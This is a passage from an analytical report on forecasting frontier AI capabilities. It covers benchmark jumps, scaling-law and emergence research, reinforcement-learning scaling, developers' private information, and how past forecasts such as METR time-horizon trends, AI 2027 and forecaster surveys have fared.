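The index may have exaggerated the jump. The AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and the company may tune its models more closely to those than to public ones. Ramez Naam had Claude Opus convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale, and the jump came out smaller. Marcus cites Naam's graph as a sign that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend. But Forecasting AI Futures did not verify the conversion, and noticed that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, though most of the others did. Tuning would also have raised the scores of earlier Claude models, so it could produce a jump between two of them only if it had suddenly become stronger.

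### Unequal jumps in different skills

Even an accurate overall score doesn't show how unevenly a model has improved. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them, which is part of the same job, was unclear.

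Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was more abrupt. This benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The extra points, about 30, came from the software around the model, so a developer could produce a large step on this test without further training.

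By the ECI's formula, going from 1% to 70.3% would take about 26 ECI points if ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is nearly two years of progress, but the rise took eight months. Either scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise much more steeply with general capability than scores on the original did, or models improved at this kind of problem much faster than they did overall. Either way, the ECI trend would have been a poor guide to the next model's score.

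Which model is ahead also depends on the broad measure used. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146.2, almost level with o3's 146.8, but its time horizon was less than half of o3's. That November, Opus 4.5 set a clear record on METR's tasks. Its ECI was 149.9, just below GPT-5's and 4 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier.

Even an accurate forecast of the next model's ECI score would only loosely predict whether people will find the model better. Hong notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models at the top of the index, but Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on it was negative, and describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted.

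### Names, dates and withheld models

Model names are a poor guide to the size of a step. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks like a minor update, yet METR's 50% horizon more than doubled. Claude Mythos 5 sounds like a new generation after Mythos Preview, but the two scored almost the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Mythos 5 scored 64.5% in June 2026 and Mythos Preview 64.7% in April, according to AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Mythos Preview had beaten the previous best score on that test, GPT-5.4 Pro's 58.7%, by 6 points.

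The release date matters because the trend keeps rising while a finished model is unreleased. At a 131-day doubling time, a two-month delay lowers a model's position relative to the trend by nearly half a doubling. Mythos Preview's date is especially debatable, since Anthropic announced the model in April without making it public. Claude Fable 5, which scored the same as Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, followed on 9 June. If Fable 5 had the same AECI score as Mythos Preview and forecasters used Fable 5's date, the jump would be about 3.5 points above the trend rather than 5.8.

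The date of the measurement can also matter. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR didn't add its horizon until 4 February 2026, the day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. For almost all the time between those two releases, anyone following METR's list would have taken Opus 4.5 as the leading model.

Withheld models create a larger gap between the public record and what developers have. METR's Frontier Risk Report, as Metavert summarises it, put the time horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. It put companies' best internal models at probably 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. At 80% success, the internal lead is 1.0 to 1.4 doublings, which is larger than almost every step in the table of records.

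A developer can also turn several internal steps into one public step by skipping releases. Suppose it trains three models, each half a doubling better than the last, and releases only the third. The public sees one jump of 1.5 doublings, although staff saw three ordinary improvements. The apparent size of Anthropic's next public step will depend partly on how many of its three unreleased models it skips.

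## Can a model's abilities be predicted from its training?

Developers can only partly predict a model's abilities from its training. Before a large training run, a developer can forecast quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text. Forecasts of how well it will do particular tasks are less reliable, especially when smaller models can't do those tasks at all, or when much of the ability will come from training after the text-prediction stage.

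### Forecasting loss

A model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 60% would have 0.51.

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

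C is training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never completely predictable. Suppose b is −0.1, c is 1, and the first term starts at 1.6. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the first term by about 21%, and four such increases bring the loss from 2.60 to 1.64. A forecaster who ignored c and assumed that every tenfold increase would cut the whole loss by the same percentage as the first one did would predict 1.51.

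OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast closely matched the actual loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with up to a thousandth of its compute. Here the formula was

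−mean of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

with α and k positive. If the left side starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, it goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. If all the problems are equally hard, the pass rate goes from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%. The score rises abruptly although the quantity behind it follows a smooth curve.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. The method only works for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast success on problems the small models never solve.

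Sometimes even the direction of a trend is misleading. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Models with the same loss

The mismatch between loss and ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also appears in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, according to figures published by Kaplan and cited in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview, so this 10-point rise is about nine months of progress.

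A model with a lower loss can even have a lower score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than about 0.90 for o1 and o3, but its AECI of 137 was lower than either model's. The main reason is again the effect of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

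Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Suppose the tokens that determine the answers to mathematics problems account for 1% of a model's total loss. Halving the loss on those tokens might greatly improve the model's mathematics scores, but it would lower the total loss by only 0.5%.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this argument and adds that no single formula suits every task, because with more training, scores on some tasks rise steadily while others level off or get worse. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. It also worked on model families it hadn't been trained on. But it needs checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), which developers of closed models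 rarely release.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come from how researchers score models. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p on each step completes a 50-step task with probability p^50.

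| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step improves steadily from the start, but if you look only at the right-hand column, the ability seems to appear suddenly somewhere above 90%.

This explains many sudden jumps, but it doesn't make success on the whole task easy to forecast. If researchers forecast that the next model's accuracy per step will be 98.5% and it turns out to be 99%, their forecast for the whole task will be 47% when the actual figure is 60%. Users also often need the whole task to succeed, since a program with one serious mistake may not run at all. And researchers can measure accuracy per step only if they know what the steps are, which is hard for open-ended work.

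The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some jumps in performance remain even with smooth metrics. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with a given ability and one without it. Suppose a larger size raises the share of runs that acquire the ability from 30% to 60%. The average over many runs rises gradually, but a developer who can train only one large model gets one that either has the ability or lacks it, so the best possible forecast is the probability that the model will have it.

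### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, so it picks the wrong answer, although it gives the right one twice the probability that the small model did.

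In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this reduces predictability. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the result followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

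Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, a smoother metric that gives partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options, but found it about as hard to predict as the rescaled probabilities. They suggest that forecasters also model how the probabilities of wrong answers change with compute.

These results are for individual questions, and errors partly cancel when researchers combine many questions. Earlier work that the paper cites found clearer trends after averaging dozens of benchmarks. This cancellation is one reason an overall index such as the ECI can rise fairly smoothly while scores on single tests fluctuate.

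### When smaller models score zero

If every small model scores close to zero on a benchmark, there is no trend to extrapolate. A model with 90% accuracy per step has about a 60% chance of failing all of a hundred 50-step tasks, so it would often score zero, just as a model with 80% accuracy per step would.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models help. In one version they put the first part of a worked solution in front of the model, and in another they show the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences each word the tested model writes. They then fit one curve to compute and help together. Its simplest form is

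score = σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is compute, H is the amount of help and σ is the logistic function. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone. If β₂ were four times β₁, showing a model half the solution would raise its score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. A small model with help can therefore stand in for a much larger one without it.

One test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. On grade-school mathematics problems, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored barely above zero without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the score of one trained with 10²³. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points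 too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The method needs hints from a worked solution or a stronger model, so it suits problems that someone can already solve. It also assumes that the large model is trained the same way as the small ones. For example, it would not have helped forecast o1 from GPT-4o, because OpenAI changed the training method as well as the scale.

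In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI already does to some extent, but he thinks it fails for tasks that AI can't do at all. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation.

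For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil would start from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person has used about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, which is less than frontier models already use in training. On this view, AI lacks an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one will take between 10³⁰ operations, his upper estimate of what the field had used so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model, then says the true probability should be significantly higher because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

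The historical examples are more convincing than this calculation. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise its result from 20% to 30%, and there is no strong reason to think every power of ten is equally likely. The calculation also concerns human-level AI over several years, so it can't show which new abilities the next model will have.

### What a given amount of compute can achieve

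Another approach is to forecast the best score that developers are likely to get from a given amount of pretraining compute, without forecasting any particular model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing model results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed:

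boundary = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary, and y₀ + L is its ceiling. The next table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ operations and shows whether a boundary fitted to models from one period held for models from the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat at first |
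| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. For example, a boundary meant to have 98% of models below it might have 96%. Knowing the compute helps, but only moderately. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error in this share was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On a second measure, which also counts how far scores are from the boundary, the sigmoid's error was about 21% lower than the flat line's.

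The test was also fairly easy, because most of the periods were three months long and Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that the earlier data already covered. A frontier model may use more compute than any model before it. Over longer periods, the boundary can shift even on a stable benchmark. In a separate analysis, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark between the earliest and latest dates in the data.

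The models were the same size throughout, so most of that gain must have come from better training methods and data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary with the same amount of compute. Forecasters would detect this change only when new models started to exceed the old boundary more often than expected.

### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

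Developers need a separate forecast for the gains from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the gains follow a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

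In their largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it, and the later results followed it closely. They did the same for a larger model, using the first 16,000 hours to forecast up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

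These forecasts cover a much smaller increase in compute than the ten-thousandfold increase in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. Doubling compute near the end of a run may also improve the model only slightly. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 5,000 hours and B is 1, the model solves 56.4% of problems after 50,000 hours and 58.1% after 100,000. A forecast of no improvement would be off by less than 2 points. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

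The curve is probably more useful for choosing between recipes early. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in longer ones. A small technical detail could also change the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. That gain is several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, and an outsider who didn't know the recipe couldn't have predicted it.

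Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on mostly mathematical test problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose with compute, but they leave open how well the gains carry over to other tests. A developer could therefore forecast a model's success on its training tasks quite well and still misjudge its ECI or time horizon.

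### What developers know that outsiders don't

All these methods work best for someone who knows how much compute a model will use and how its training will differ from that of earlier models. Developers know both but usually keep them secret. Even in the report that described its successful forecasts, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. So outsiders could see that the forecasts had worked but couldn't use the same method to forecast GPT-5.

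Outside estimates of compute can be far off. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. His limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of the 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes to Anthropic. Such errors can greatly distort forecasts. Ho and colleagues' formulas imply that, with the same algorithms, ten times as much compute gives a time horizon about four times as long. An outsider who overestimated the next model's compute tenfold, but was right about its predecessor's, would therefore expect about two doublings too many in the time horizon.

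A developer's advantage over outsiders in predicting a model's abilities grows as training proceeds. Before a run, its staff can test a new method on small models. During the run, they can measure the loss and test checkpoints. By the end, they can test the finished model, sometimes months before anyone else. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. For much of that time, Anthropic could run benchmarks on a model whose abilities outsiders still had to predict.

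Developers are more cautious about models they haven't trained yet. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and planned to record forecasts for a range of abilities before starting future large training runs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that if it better understood how it produces models, it would have a better chance of linking inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet consider the link well understood. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

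Anthropic makes forecasts for its future models, and METR saw them, along with internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and the compute devoted to each. Even with these data, METR remained unsure how fast progress was and how much AI contributed to it, although both are harder to estimate than one model's future scores.

Outsiders can't check how good the forecasts are, because METR was not free to publish them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some new figures, including that 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Readers can't tell from this share how much compute there is in total or how much the next model will use. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators working at the company access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If those evaluators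 could publish dated forecasts alongside the later results, the public could see how much private information improves a forecast.

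## How accurate have short-range forecasts been?

Forecasts made about a year ahead have been fairly accurate for benchmark scores, but too low for time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Progress has been slower than in the boldest forecasts, in which AI takes over its own development around 2027, but the gap is smaller than many of their critics expected.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a date

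*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., February 2025) compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score from its release date or training compute. Two fit a sigmoid directly from the date or compute to the score. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use that to predict the score. This measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The intermediate step can help with a new benchmark that few models have taken, because many more models have an Elo or PC-1 score.

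"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" tested six forecasting methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. One of the better methods predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The paper used this method for its forecasts.

For SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, they forecast that in early 2026 models with a simple scaffold would solve 55%, and models whose developers had worked hard to get the best out of them would solve 85%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was about 4 points too high. That result doesn't test the lower forecast, which assumed a much simpler setup. The 30-point gap between the forecasts shows how much a forecast can depend on the software around the model, and should not be read as a probability range.

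A 4-point error is larger than it sounds when scores are near the top of a test's scale. The forecast implied that 15% of the problems would remain unsolved, but the best model failed to solve 19%, about a quarter more.

### METR's trend as a forecast

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025 and noted that models from 2024 had improved faster. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR staff member later extended both trends, using a four-month doubling time for the faster one, and guessed that future models would stay closer to the faster trend.

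The next table starts all the trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025.

| Doubling time | Forecast for April 2026 | Forecast for mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 4.2 hours | 9 hours |
| 143 days (2024 models) | 7.2 hours | 21 hours |
| 4 months (since 2024) | 10 hours | 36 hours |
| **Measured** | 17.4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | About 40 hours |

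Every trend was too low on both dates. The long-run trend was too low by a factor of four, and would still be too low by a factor of two if its starting value were doubled to allow for measurement error. It predicted a 17.4-hour horizon in May 2027, 13 months after Mythos Preview arrived. The four-month trend was much closer. Its small error in November could come from METR's change of tasks, or from the model's release date, which was earlier than the date in the table.

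Horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) at the end of 2029 on the seven-month trend and at the end of 2027 on the four-month trend. Neither date has arrived. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, they will reach one working month by about the middle of 2027.

### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the forecasting model released with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The model forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolates the time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubling in 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and Jurkovic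 gave 40%. They put most of the remaining probability on a constant doubling time.

Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years. The table shows when their central values reach each level, before the model's other adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
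| 10 years (about 20,000 hours) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The 80-fold difference in the requirement moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if the doubling time keeps shrinking, because the extrapolated horizon then becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whatever the requirement is.

Critics objected to this property. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite, so an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day. The model also treated the 10% as certain, with little justification for choosing it. Even the runs with a "constant" doubling time curved upward, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research. When the model was run backwards, that assumption made progress in 2022 much slower than it would have been under Jurkovic's own estimate of how much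 AI helped research.

Lifland's May 2025 revision of the model moved the median for the time-horizon version from 2027 to 2029, and the 80% range from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug that had exaggerated AI's help with research and made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, and his overall median was already 2030 in April 2025.

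The AI Futures Project has since graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-Bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast you use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the project had shared widely. That graph contained an error and didn't match the model, so comparing new results with it didn't test the model's forecast.

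Early agreement with a forecast is also weak evidence for it when most of the predicted growth comes at the end. The same typical run predicts an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The 50% horizon was about 40 hours in November, and 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than 50% horizons, so the current 80% horizon is probably 4 to 10 hours. The forecast is therefore likely to be too high by at least a factor of ten.

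In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may be because the team dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute.

The team's own forecasts became later during 2025, then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

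By August the team no longer relied mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2 times, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and again gives a date in the first half of 2028. This target is clearer, but the current speed-up is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

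### Powerful AI by early 2027?

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He proposed counting the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't run AI research without people.

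Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts, so Greenblatt worked backwards to find what would have to happen in 2026. AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and do all their work by December. He expected progress to be three or four times slower than that. His median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would make engineers 1.75 times as fast and would usually complete tasks that take an engineer nearly a day.

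Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. He read METR's trend as giving horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached both in April. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speed-up for engineers at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by spring. The spring figure was already most of the way to his median for December, and not far below the 1.8 times in the timeline he had thought very unlikely.

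In April, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that he may also have underestimated AI's effect on research. In November 2025 he estimated that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up overall progress by only 70%, and he saw about a 15% chance of a more than tenfold engineering speed-up by the end of 2026. METR's central estimates put AI's boost to overall progress at roughly 70%. If those estimates and his conversion from engineering speed to overall progress are both right, engineers have become about 10 times as fast, which he had considered unlikely. But METR's estimates could easily be too high, or his conversion could be wrong.

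Anthropic's forecast may still be wrong. Claude led 26% of the company's model research in August 2026, which is far from doing all of it by the following spring. Greenblatt says another Anthropic forecast has already failed. In March 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast several results for the end of 2025. They could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 421 people who took part, most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes.

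| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
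| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%, so these forecasters judged their uncertainty about benchmarks quite well. They were overconfident about revenue and public opinion (the last two rows), where 65% of the intervals contained the result. The 81% figure depends on only five results, though, because all the forecasters' intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same number.

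The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. o3 was announced during the survey and raised the best score from 2% to 24%. This moved the median forecast for the following December from about 30% too low, among people who answered before the announcement, to about 10% too high, among those who answered afterwards. The two errors offset each other in the overall median.

People's forecasts for Cybench were wrong for a different reason. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would draw attention to their models' hacking ability.

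The largest miss was on revenue, which was 1.9 times the median forecast. About half of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The rest came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.8, or 1.4 times as much.

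People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as those who expected it later.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low on revenue. In January 2026 she published medians for the end of that year, including a 24-hour time horizon and an ECI of 169. The best models at the time had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an ECI of 154. By March she had written in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's 40-hour result in November is about equal to her 80th percentile, so she had given a higher result about a 20% chance.

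Her two forecasts weren't quite consistent. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a rise of 15 ECI points corresponds to three doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. Her ECI forecast, which continued the index's straight line, thus implied a better forecast for the horizon than the one she made. The ECI has been close to her line. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 161 in August, when the line would have reached 163.

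She also listed tasks she was about 80% sure AI would manage by December. One was playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in June after about 50 hours of play, close to the time a child would need.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested forecasters over a longer period. In 2022 it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first.

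Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Experts and superforecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

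Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

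The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a different panel every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. If the 80% horizon is now 4 to 10 hours, all three medians were too low.

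### Do people just underestimate exponential growth?

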